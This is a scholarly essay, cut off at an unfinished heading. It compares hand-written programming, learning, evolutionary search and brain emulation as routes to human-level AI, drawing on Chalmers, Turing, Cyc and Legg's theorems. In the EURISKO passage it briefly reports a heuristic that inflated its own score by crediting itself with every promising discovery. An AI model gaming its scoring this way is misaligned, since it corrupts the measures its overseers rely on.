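# Hand-written programming, evolutionary search and copying the brain as routes to human-level AI

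## Human-level AI and four ways to get it

Human-level AI is a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks, judged by what it does. Researchers have disagreed about how to build one since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to write its program by hand. A program is a list of instructions that a computer follows exactly, and the oldest proposal is for people to write all the instructions that matter. Others have thought that job too large and proposed either a process that tries many candidate programs and keeps the better ones, much as natural selection did with animals, or copying the human brain, the one working example. Sceptics of copying think a machine equivalent to the brain would be very hard to build directly.

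Developers train the strongest systems of 2026 by gradient descent, which adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a system, step by step, to reduce its measured error. The question of how to reach human-level AI is therefore about what has already happened as well as what comes next.

### What counts as human level

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines human-level AI as a system "at least as intelligent as an average human". He also defines two higher levels, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human and a system as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. All three definitions assume that the intelligence of any system, natural or artificial, can be measured by a single value. Chalmers grants that many people reject this assumption, but his main argument, about machines that design ever better machines, doesn't need it, because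 one can compare systems on a particular capacity such as programming skill.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on what human evolution implies for AI, use a definition that is stricter than Chalmers's in one way, because it requires a system to match or exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A machine might prove theorems better than any mathematician but be unable to plan a family's week. On a single scale, its mathematics may make up for its planning, depending on how the scale weights the two. Under a domain-by-domain definition, the mathematics cannot compensate, and a machine with more than a few such gaps fails. Chalmers's wording is more exact about which humans the machine must match. Shulman and Bostrom do not say whether they mean ordinary people or specialists, and matching the average person at law or chemistry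 is far easier than matching a lawyer or a chemist.

A system that passed the domain-by-domain test would probably be better than people in some domains. Software already outdoes people in many fields, so a uniformly human level of performance is unlikely, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. A system passes only once it reaches human level in its weakest domain, and by then it may be far ahead in others. Shulman and Bostrom allow one exception, a close emulation of a human brain, which would presumably have a person's mix of strengths and weaknesses.

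Judging AI by what it does avoids a dispute. Some philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, have argued that even a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind and no real intelligence. Chalmers disagrees, but he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, because machines that produce superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. By this standard, a copy of a brain needs only the features that the original's behaviour depends on, though how many features that is remains disputed.

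### The four routes

Chalmers lists four ways in which human-level AI might first arrive, and adds that others may exist.

In direct programming, people write the program from scratch, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world. They have to put their own understanding of how to reason, plan or hold a conversation into the code.

In machine learning, people build an initial system and a learning algorithm. The algorithm then improves the system through contact with the right sort of environment, usually by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers on which its behaviour depends. A thermostat has one parameter, the temperature at which the heating comes on, while a large neural network, a system of many simple, connected calculating units, has billions.

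Artificial evolution starts from a population of programs, makes varied copies of them and selects among the copies. It is a form of search, a procedure that generates candidates, scores each one and uses the scores to choose what to try next. The fitness function assigns the scores. In a search for better chess programs, it could be a tournament. Shulman and Bostrom note that the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, because the computer has to test every candidate. Engineers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, performed about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, or ten thousand million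 million operations each second.

Brain emulation means simulating a brain neuron by neuron, closely enough that the simulation behaves approximately as the original would. This requires knowing what the brain's parts are, how each part responds to its inputs and how the parts connect, but not why the brain works.

Chalmers introduces emulation and evolution through two arguments that human-level AI is possible: the brain looks like a machine that people could eventually simulate, and evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight. He then adds direct programming and machine learning as further possibilities. He doubts that direct programming will be the route that succeeds, but he doesn't rule out the other three or name a favourite.

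He gives no argument for the doubt at that point. Straight afterwards he says that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, with a run of optimistic predictions and disappointments. But his examples are direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, so the record up to 2010 cannot explain why he singles out direct programming. He may come closer to a reason earlier in the article, where he says he thinks the main bottleneck is software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If so, a method that requires people to devise those algorithms faces a greater obstacle than one that finds them by search or copies them from a brain. He does not draw that inference there, and a search can also fail to find good algorithms.

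### The 2009 talk

He had been more willing to name a favourite a year earlier, when he spoke on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on machines that surpass human intelligence. Wood (2009), who was in the audience, wrote up the talk the next day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* and recorded the speaker's short verdict on each route. The table lists those verdicts beside the 2010 article's assessment of whether each method is "extendible", meaning that people could easily improve it to get more intelligent systems.

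| Route | Remark in the 2009 talk | Extendible, according to the 2010 article? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct programming | "really hard" | Likely |
| Machine learning | "still hard" | Likely |
| Brain emulation | "not extendible" | Not clearly, and not on its own |
| Artificial evolution | "where my money is" | Likely |

Two other reports from the event agree that he favoured simulated evolution. According to a live account in The New Atlantis, he said that direct human methods would not work and that simulated evolution was the most plausible way. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he rejected brain emulation as the path to superintelligent AI and proposed to plant programs in a simulated environment and select the smartest, with human intelligence as the proof of concept. Both reports are brief notes by listeners, so they are better evidence of which route he preferred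 than of his reasons.

The talk was about how to get beyond human-level AI, so its list is not a ranking of ways to reach that level. Brain emulation does badly in the list because of its limits, not because it is hard to build. As Chalmers explains in the article, a more exact emulation of a person's brain is still that person's brain, and past a certain point better emulation does not yield more intelligence. Faster hardware might help, and so might altering the emulated brain, but altering it would amount to a different method. This objection does not matter if the goal is only a machine as capable as a person. The objection to direct programming still applies to that goal, since a program that is too hard to write for a superhuman machine may well be too hard to write for a human-level one.

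Wood reports that the talk presented simulated evolution as the most plausible route and also the safest, because people could watch the new intelligences inside a sealed virtual world before letting anything out. Safety is a reason to prefer this route, but it doesn't affect whether the route would work.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later answer to his critics, Chalmers relies mainly on the argument from brain emulation to show that human-level AI is possible. He gives the argument from evolution a secondary role because he thinks it is weakened by doubts about the complexity and luck involved in natural evolution. One can consistently hold that emulation is the better proof that human-level AI is possible and that evolution is more likely to lead beyond it.

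The reporter for The New Atlantis objected that to simulate anything like human intelligence, somebody first has to discern the function it computes. If neither studying the brain nor direct engineering had revealed that function, he thought it unclear what else would. The objection has force against direct programming, because people must be able to specify in detail what they want the machine to do. It is much weaker against search, which requires only that people can recognise and score better performance. Chalmers gives a similar answer to a critic who had claimed that building a more-than-human mind requires complete self-knowledge. He replies that emulation could succeed by brute force with little theory, and that evolution or machine learning might arrive at intelligence by a path quite unlike the human one. Both replies show only that ignorance of how intelligence works does not rule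 out a successful search.

### Who supplied the details?

A useful way to tell the routes apart is to ask who or what supplied the details that make a system competent, because its behaviour alone cannot show which route produced it. Chalmers touches on the same difference when he discusses how to give an AI good values. The maker of a directly programmed AI can try to write the values in. If the AI is learned or evolved, its maker cannot directly control the final state, but can influence the starting state, the algorithm and the course of the training or selection.

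Junk-mail filters are a useful example because they can be built in several ways. The first is direct programming, in which people supply the details. A programmer writes every rule, such as one that rejects a message if the sender is unknown and the text mentions a lottery prize. Whenever the filter blocks a message, one can identify the line of code responsible and the person who wrote it.

Now suppose that the programmer writes 200 such rules but leaves open how much each should count. Every rule *i* gets a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the filter computes a score for each message,

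*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>200</sub>*r*<sub>200</sub>,

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the message fits rule *i* and 0 if it does not. The filter rejects the message if *s* is above some threshold. A tuning procedure then runs the filter over 10,000 messages that people have already sorted, and changes the weights until the filter makes few mistakes. The weights are parameters, and the procedure supplied them. The rules still came from a person, and most of what the filter "knows" about junk mail is in the rules.

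In an evolved filter, the rules about junk mail come from a search rather than from the programmer. The computer generates a thousand short programs by randomly combining basic operations, such as looking for a word or comparing two counts. The fitness function is the share of the 10,000 messages that a program sorts correctly. The computer discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

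A trained neural network has no readable rules of this kind. The programmer decides how many units it has and how they connect, and writes the training procedure. The parameters, say a million of them, start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them using the same sorted messages. The ability to recognise junk mail comes from these adjusted values, which no person chose.

A rough way to apply the test is to remove whatever the automatic procedure supplied and see how well each filter still works. The rule-based filter loses nothing. Setting all 200 weights of the tuned filter to the same value will make it worse, but it should still catch a good deal of junk. Replacing the evolved program with a random one from the first generation, or the trained parameters with random numbers, will leave a filter that does about as well as random guessing.

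There is no sharp boundary between these filters. If the programmer with the 200 rules replaces them with 50,000 very crude ones of the form "the message contains this word", one for each word in a dictionary, the formula gets longer but is otherwise the same. Yet the programmer has now written almost nothing about junk mail, and nearly all the competence comes from the weights. Mathematically, the result is a neural network with a single unit. Steps like this lead gradually from direct programming to machine learning, so it makes more sense to ask how much of a system's competence people wrote than whether they wrote it.

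People also contribute to the learned and evolved filters. They sorted the 10,000 messages using their knowledge of junk mail, although nobody had to write down how they recognized it. They also chose the basic operations from which the evolved programs are built, and a good choice can make the search much shorter.

In brain emulation, engineers write the simulator, but a scan of a particular brain supplies the details. Natural evolution and a lifetime of learning have already shaped that brain, so the engineers would be reusing the results of a search and a training process.

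The routes can also be nested. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a fitness function for evolving intelligence would have to simulate each candidate's brain development and learning before scoring it. Selection would then produce each candidate's initial structure, and learning would produce the rest, inside a simulated environment that people had programmed by hand.

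## What would have to be written by hand, and what Cyc showed

### Turing's estimate

Direct programming requires people to supply every detail of a system's competence, so its prospects depend partly on how many details there are. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made an estimate for a machine that could play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. This is an easier target than human-level AI, which must handle virtually all cognitive tasks, far more than five minutes of conversation can cover.

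Turing guessed that such a machine would need to store about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (zeros and ones), half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He was himself producing about a thousand digits of program a day. The labour follows by division:

10<sup>9</sup> digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 10<sup>6</sup> days of work

10<sup>6</sup> days ÷ 365 ≈ 2,700 worker-years

2,700 worker-years ÷ 50 years ≈ 55 workers

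Turing's own estimate was that the job would take about sixty workers fifty years, or 3,000 worker-years. That allows for no days off, and at 250 working days a year the job would take 4,000 worker-years. He pointed out that his estimate also assumes no work is thrown away.

Turing's weakest assumption is that the program would need only 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> digits. Turing favoured the low end and supposed that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. If the program had to fill 10<sup>10</sup> digits, the labour would rise to 30,000 worker-years, and at 10<sup>15</sup> it would be three billion. But the labour could also be lower than he calculated. He assumed that people would write everything in the store, although a running machine could fill part of it, and one line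 in a modern programming language stands for many machine instructions.

Governments and companies have funded larger projects than the one Turing estimated, sixty people working for fifty years, and he concluded only that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". But his estimate measures the labour of writing the program down, and it holds only if the sixty workers already know what to write.

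### The child machine

Turing's faster method was to write a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something similar would be easy to program. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

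Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He gave two reasons to expect the experimenter to be faster. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

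The second reason fits badly with a remark later in the same paper, that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Such a teacher can still compare the results of two machines, but will have much more trouble finding out why one is worse. Turing had little evidence either way. He had taught one child machine a few things by reward and punishment, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

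Turing left open how much people should write into the child machine at the start. They might keep it as simple as possible, or build in a complete system of logical inference and fill most of its memory with definitions and propositions.

### What makes the knowledge hard to write

Cyc, the largest attempt to write everyday knowledge by hand, is close to the second of those designs. It consists of common-sense statements in a logical language and programs that draw conclusions from them. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. From 1995 he did so at his own company, Cycorp. Cyc's builders ran into most of the known obstacles to direct programming and described several of them in print.

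People rarely state what they expect everyone to know. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Even children's encyclopaedias are unlikely to contain such facts. Cyc's staff looked for them by reading ordinary texts and marking where a writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. A single short sentence can keep a trained person busy for some time. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, discuss a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". The wet head obviously belongs to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", the wet thing belongs to the barn. So the staff would write down that horses have heads, that barns don't and that barns have roofs. Then they would generalise from horses to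 animals, and add that an animal normally has one head, that it keeps the same head for life and that two horses do not share one.

Nearly all such statements have exceptions. You can see a heart during heart surgery, for example, and you cannot see a nose in the dark. Turing had similarly pointed out that a driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault may light both. Adding a rule that it is then safest to stop may cause trouble in some other case. Cyc's builders responded by treating almost every assertion as true by default, so that more specific information can override it. They also filed assertions under explicit contexts, so that Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. This prevents many contradictions, but the writers also have to decide in which contexts each assertion holds.

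The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a household robot's program contains the rule that moving a cup from the table to the shelf puts the cup on the shelf. This rule does not imply that the cup is still blue, the lamp is still on or the cat is still asleep. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 extra statements to specify which actions do not affect which facts. A default rule that facts persist unless something changes them can replace most of these statements. But the programmer then has to list the indirect changes, such as that the tea moves with the cup, and the default gives a wrong answer wherever the list has a gap. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project from April 2025, Liu retells such a case. An early version of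 Cyc inferred that a bronze statue was still a statue after melting into slag. Bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had entered that a statue has to keep its shape.

Rules that are sensible on their own can also produce nonsense when combined. In another of Liu's stories, a researcher had represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". The same system had a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they cannot swim and have no friends to rescue them. The program concluded that gravity had drowned, because gravity has no arms, legs or friends. A million rules form about 500 billion pairs, far too many for people to check. The builders of expert systems, programs that contain a specialist's rules, often gave each rule a number to settle conflicts. Lenat says they ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule narrowly beat another, which becomes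 unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's programs instead collect arguments for and against an answer and usually prefer the more specific arguments. For example, the rule that gym teachers don't sit a lot at work would override the rule that teachers typically do.

A program that contains all the right statements must still find the ones that answer a question. Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Six statements are enough to answer: people love their children; a daughter is one's child; a first step is a significant accomplishment; someone who sees an event knows who did what; a loved one's accomplishment makes a person happy; and happy people smile. The program starts from the assumption that the person is *not* smiling, combines statements two at a time, and reaches a contradiction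 after about six steps.

Searching for the correct inferences is easy with six assertions and hard with millions. If ten statements could apply at each of six steps, there would be a million paths to try, and Cyc's arguments often run to a hundred steps. Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first thought this search was the main problem. Turing had anticipated this problem, noting that the choice among permitted steps separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

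Cyc's builders sped up its reasoning by writing more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning programs. One solves quadratic equations, and another stores chains of locations in advance so that it can immediately look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The builders kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but switched it off after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had timed out in it. When Cyc was too slow on a new task, they asked human experts how to avoid such cumbersome reasoning and turned the answer into another program. They were therefore writing methods of thinking by hand as well as facts.

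The remaining obstacle is perception. The assertion that cats breathe contains a symbol for cats, but it does not enable a program to find the cat in a photograph. To write that ability by hand, a programmer would have to define a cat by the brightness of millions of pixels, for every posture and every kind of light. Lenat and Marcus grant that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Lenat did not think a machine needed a body or senses to be intelligent, and a system that answers typed questions can do without them, but human-level AI has to handle tasks that involve looking at things.

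### Why Lenat began Cyc

Lenat had earlier hoped that a fairly small program could discover most of what it needed. For his doctoral thesis in 1976 he wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as generalising any concept that has very few examples. By combining and altering concepts, AM reportedly arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After that it produced little of interest. Lenat reckoned that each discovery had drawn on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic had contributed to about 24 discoveries. AM had no way to create new heuristics, so if Lenat was right, its discoveries could not much outnumber the heuristics it started with.

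Lenat's next program after AM, EURISKO, could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. He ran it overnight, then deleted bad heuristics and added others in the morning. In 1981 it helped him win a tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller* with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while typical opponents had about twenty large ships. Lenat claimed 60 per cent of the credit for the win. One heuristic got nearly the highest possible score because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared. Eventually EURISKO stalled too, because its rules for inventing heuristics stopped working, as AM's rules for inventing concepts had.

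Lenat concluded that people do not get stuck like this because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge. The two programs are weak evidence for that, because they show that his methods stalled without common sense, but not that common sense would have kept them going. Other researchers could not investigate this themselves because Lenat never published either program's code.

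Lenat also didn't think that a machine could pick up the knowledge by reading. He compares "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending in "advocated violence". To tell who "they" are, a reader must already know something about police and demonstrators. A machine therefore needs some common sense before it can acquire more by reading. People could supply this by entering about a million statements by hand. The machine would then learn much of the rest from texts and, later, from its own experiments. Cyc was therefore planned as a child machine that would start with a great deal of knowledge, not as a whole adult mind written by hand.

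### How an assertion works

One of the everyday assertions in Lenat's 1995 article says that of any two professions, either one is a specialisation of the other or they are probably independent. The knowledge base then contained about a thousand occupations. Its authors entered roughly a thousand statements that place an occupation under a broader one, such as "surgeons are doctors" and "masons are builders", and a single general rule, which in outline reads:

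for all professions *x* and *y*, if *x* is not a kind of *y* and *y* is not a kind of *x*, then someone who is an *x* is probably not a *y*.

Suppose a user asks whether a certain surgeon is also a plumber. The program follows the links upwards from "surgeon" and finds "doctor" but not "plumber". It does the same from "plumber", then applies the general rule and answers "probably not". A more specific statement about this surgeon would override that answer. Without the general rule, the staff would have needed about a million separate statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". The number of assertions is therefore a poor measure of how much Cyc contains, as Lenat remarked, because a better rule makes the number smaller.

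### How much people wrote

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues published a plan to encode 30,000 encyclopaedia articles, most of them a single paragraph long, at about one working day per paragraph. They expected this to take 150 person-years. They soon decided to encode what an encyclopaedia leaves out instead, and around 1990 they moved to a more expressive logical language and had to re-enter much of their work. Lenat predicted that in about 1995 Cyc would be ready to learn by reading. In 2001 he predicted 100 million assertions by 2007. Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions after four decades, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, which is thirteen times the labour first planned.

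| Estimate or report | Material | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, estimate of 1950 | 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits | 3,000 worker-years |
| Cyc's first plan, 1985 | 30,000 encyclopaedia articles | 150 person-years |
| Lenat, report of 1995 | about 1 million handcrafted assertions | 100 person-years |
| Lenat and Marcus, report of 2023 | "tens of millions" of assertions | 2,000 person-years |

Lenat and Marcus describe all of these tens of millions of assertions as "hand-authored". No outsider has counted them, and other figures make the description doubtful. In 1995 Lenat distinguished a million handcrafted assertions from "millions more" that Cyc's programs had inferred and stored, and it is unclear whether the later totals include such inferred statements. Two thousand person-years is about 4 million hours, which leaves eight minutes for each of 30 million assertions even if nobody did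 anything else. Lenat estimated that eliciting, writing and testing one rule took about 80 minutes, and at that pace 4 million hours would yield only 3 million rules.

The costs also suggest that software or existing data supplied much of the later growth. Liu calculates that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015, while a person-year cost about $100,000 throughout. At 70 cents each, one employee adds about 140,000 assertions a year, or one every fifty seconds. People can approve statements at that speed, but they can hardly work them out and formalise them. The number of assertions that people wrote may be nearer a few million.

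Little can be learned about Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years from the 2,000 that went into Cyc, although the figures are close. Turing based his estimate on the digits of machine code to be written, but Cyc's total includes research, abandoned designs and 1,100 reasoning programs. Turing was also estimating the work needed to build a machine that could play the imitation game, whereas Cyc's total is the work its staff had done when they stopped, at no particular milestone.

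A rough conversion into binary digits, Turing's unit, is more informative. Cyc had about 100,000 basic concepts in 1995. Identifying one of them takes 17 binary digits, so a three-part statement like "surgeons are doctors" takes about 50. Thirty million statements of that length come to 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits, more than the 10<sup>9</sup> Turing allowed for the whole machine. Yet by Lenat and Marcus's own account, Cyc handles conversation less well than the chatbots of 2023. Either Turing's estimate was too low or Cyc did not contain the right information, and we cannot tell which from this conversion.

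### What Cyc achieved, and the case for explicit knowledge

Cycorp has survived as a business. About half of its income at first came from the US government, but since 2016 it has relied on commercial work alone. Its best-documented customer is the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid worked with the clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return the patients and its chain of reasoning. In the version that Liu examined, doctors had to assemble the final query from fragments Cyc offered, so the software did not have to understand free English. Lenat's own figure is that 95 per cent of the assertions used to answer the clinic's queries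 were already in Cyc. If it is right, it is good evidence that general knowledge can be reused.

A second project with the clinic made better use of explicit reasoning. Researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain a given link. One chain led from a mutation to bone loss and early osteoporosis in about ten steps. These chains usually implied something else that the researchers could check in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D.

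Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. Efforts to have Cyc learn by reading never succeeded, although Lenat spoke in 2016 of the "doneness" of Cyc. Cycorp published no results on public benchmarks, and the known commercial uses resemble what ordinary database and expert-system firms sell. The firm was still advertising its technology in 2025, but did not reply when Liu asked about benchmarks and whether its hospital work continued.

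Cycorp's secrecy makes part of this verdict hard to test. In 2015 Marcus himself, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had complained that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had accomplished. But Lenat's failed predictions are public, and they count heavily against his plan. They are weaker evidence against hand-written knowledge in general, because Cyc was one project with one kind of logic. One case is also not enough to establish that learning always overtakes hand-written knowledge, a claim the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson.

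Lenat and Marcus defend explicit knowledge mainly on grounds of trust. They list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explanation, deduction and the revision of earlier beliefs, and argue that large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) struggle with most of them. Some of their evidence is dated. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. This mistake is weak evidence about later models.

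Lenat and Marcus's argument about checking has held up better. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each premise, so a doctor who doubts the answer can find the faulty premise. A language model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. Lenat and Marcus also argue that text leaves out what everyone knows, such as that people believe cats can breathe. They may underestimate what a system can learn from text, since an unstated fact can still affect what people write about cats.

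None of this is an argument that direct programming alone could lead to human-level AI. Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that its reasoning is often too slow. They propose a hybrid in which Cyc would check a language model's claims and the model would translate English into candidate assertions for Cyc. They tried the translation with GPT-3, an early language model, on a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked almost right, but it represented the date as the thing that touched the object. They thought repairing such drafts might still take less work than having Cyc translate the English unaided.

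## Whether intelligence is too complex to write

Cyc's failure might have been due to its logic or its timing, but a more general argument would rule out every project of the same kind. It has three premises:

1. A program for human-level intelligence is long.
2. People cannot articulate most of what the program would contain.
3. People cannot write by hand what is both long and beyond their power to articulate.

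If all three hold, neither a better logic nor a larger staff would have made Cyc succeed.

### The length of the program

The human genome offers a rough upper limit on the length. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and since each pair is one of four possibilities, two binary digits are enough to record it:

3.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> base pairs × 2 digits = 6.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits ≈ 775 megabytes

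An embryo that starts with the human genome can grow into an intelligent adult, so the instructions for building a human learner seem to fit into less than 800 megabytes. The part that matters for intelligence is probably much smaller, because the genome also contains instructions for livers and toenails, and long stretches of it are repeats that a computer could compress.

A program of 775 megabytes would be large by the standards of modern software, but not unheard of. At 40 characters a line, it would have about 19 million lines of code, fewer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. At Turing's pace of a thousand digits a day, writing it would take about 17,000 worker-years.

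However, the limit applies only to what a person starts life with. A genome contains no French or chess openings. Its size is therefore some evidence about the size of Turing's child machine, but an adult's knowledge, written out by hand, could take up far more space.

A more serious objection is that a genome does nothing by itself. It needs a living cell to read it and a developing body in which the products of its genes can interact. Similarly, a one-line program that calls a large library is short only because somebody else wrote the library. A fair count would include what the cell and body contribute.

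The cell's machinery consists largely of proteins, for which the genome already has the instructions, and the laws of physics can be stated briefly. The genome's 800 megabytes may therefore be a reasonable measure of the information needed to build a brain. But a program based on the genome would have to simulate an embryo molecule by molecule, which no computer can do. A program that people could run would have to describe the brain at a higher level, and nobody knows how long that description would be.

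A short program can also be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key takes up only 16 bytes, yet a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all. So the genome's size is weak evidence that people could write the program. The premise about length matters less than whether people have, or could get, the knowledge to choose the right program among the many of that length.

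### Legg's theorem about powerful predictors

Perhaps a very short program could learn everything else. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied a mathematical version of this idea. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that predict sequences of binary digits. A predictor *p* receives the first *n* digits of a sequence and guesses the next one. It "learns to predict" the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg assumes that the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

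The complexity *K* of a sequence is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… goes on for ever but has a tiny *K*, because a very short program can print it. In the same way, *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as *p*. Legg's theorem is:

if *p* learns to predict every sequence with *K* ≤ *n*, then *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

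where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*.

The proof pairs any predictor with a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the sequence this produces. The second program consists of the predictor and a short wrapper, so its sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor has a complexity of 10,000 digits and the wrapper adds 100, the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,100. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of a million must therefore have a complexity of at least about a million. Legg also shows that it need not be much more complex than that.

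The theorem requires a long program only for a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. This includes sequences like the one in the proof, which is constructed only to defeat one particular predictor. No person could learn all of these sequences either, so the theorem does not set a minimum length for a program that matches people.

Legg weakens the case further by proving that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit, for large enough *n*, takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute. After seeing *n* digits, the predictor runs all programs of up to *n* digits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each, keeps those whose output agrees with the sequence so far, and predicts the next digit that the first of them prints. Only sequences that are "practically impossible to compute" require a complex predictor, and there is no obvious reason to think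 conversation or household chores are like that.

But nobody could use this short predictor, because after only 100 digits it would need up to 2<sup>202</sup> (about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup>) steps. AI developers need a program fast enough to run, and neither result settles whether a short one exists. Legg points out that his theorem also has versions for complexity measures that count computing time. A fast predictor will always fail on some sequence barely harder to compute than its own predictions, though that sequence may again be one that nobody would ever encounter.

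The theorem also does not favour search over writing by hand, since it applies to any predictor, however it was made. If a search program uses no outside data or random numbers, its result cannot be much more complex than the program itself, because running the program is enough to produce the result. A search or training process can exceed this limit only by taking in complexity from elsewhere, such as random variation or a large body of data. This is an advantage over a programmer, who has to type in all the complexity, but it comes from the data and the random variation, not from searching as such.

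Legg's last theorem is that, for any consistent formal system that can express claims about what predictors learn, there is a number *m* such that, for every *n* above *m*, the system cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*. Legg thinks *m* would be about 1,000 for reasonable choices of system. He infers that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is a problem for someone who hopes to derive intelligence from a theory and prove that the design works. It matters less to a programmer who writes something, tests it and fixes it, because that method is already experimental.

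### What people know but cannot say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands but usually cannot say how, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. If much of human competence is tacit, programmers cannot get it by asking people or examining their own thoughts.

Polanyi had earlier used the example of riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a slower cyclist must turn more sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride. Yet somebody worked it out, and an engineer can put it into a program that balances a bicycle. The premise therefore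 requires that outside investigators with instruments and mathematics be unable to describe a skill, not just the people who perform it.

Programmers had little success with perception for a long time. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large and efficient parts of the brain for it. Abstract thought is recent, so people are not very good at it and have to do it slowly and consciously, which means they can also describe it to a programmer.

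Moravec's observation supports the premise that intelligence is too complex to write, but only for seeing, hearing and moving. Programmers have had good explicit methods for algebra, scheduling and draughts for decades. The observation also covers only what is hard to program by hand, so a system that learns to see from examples doesn't contradict it.

### The bitter lesson

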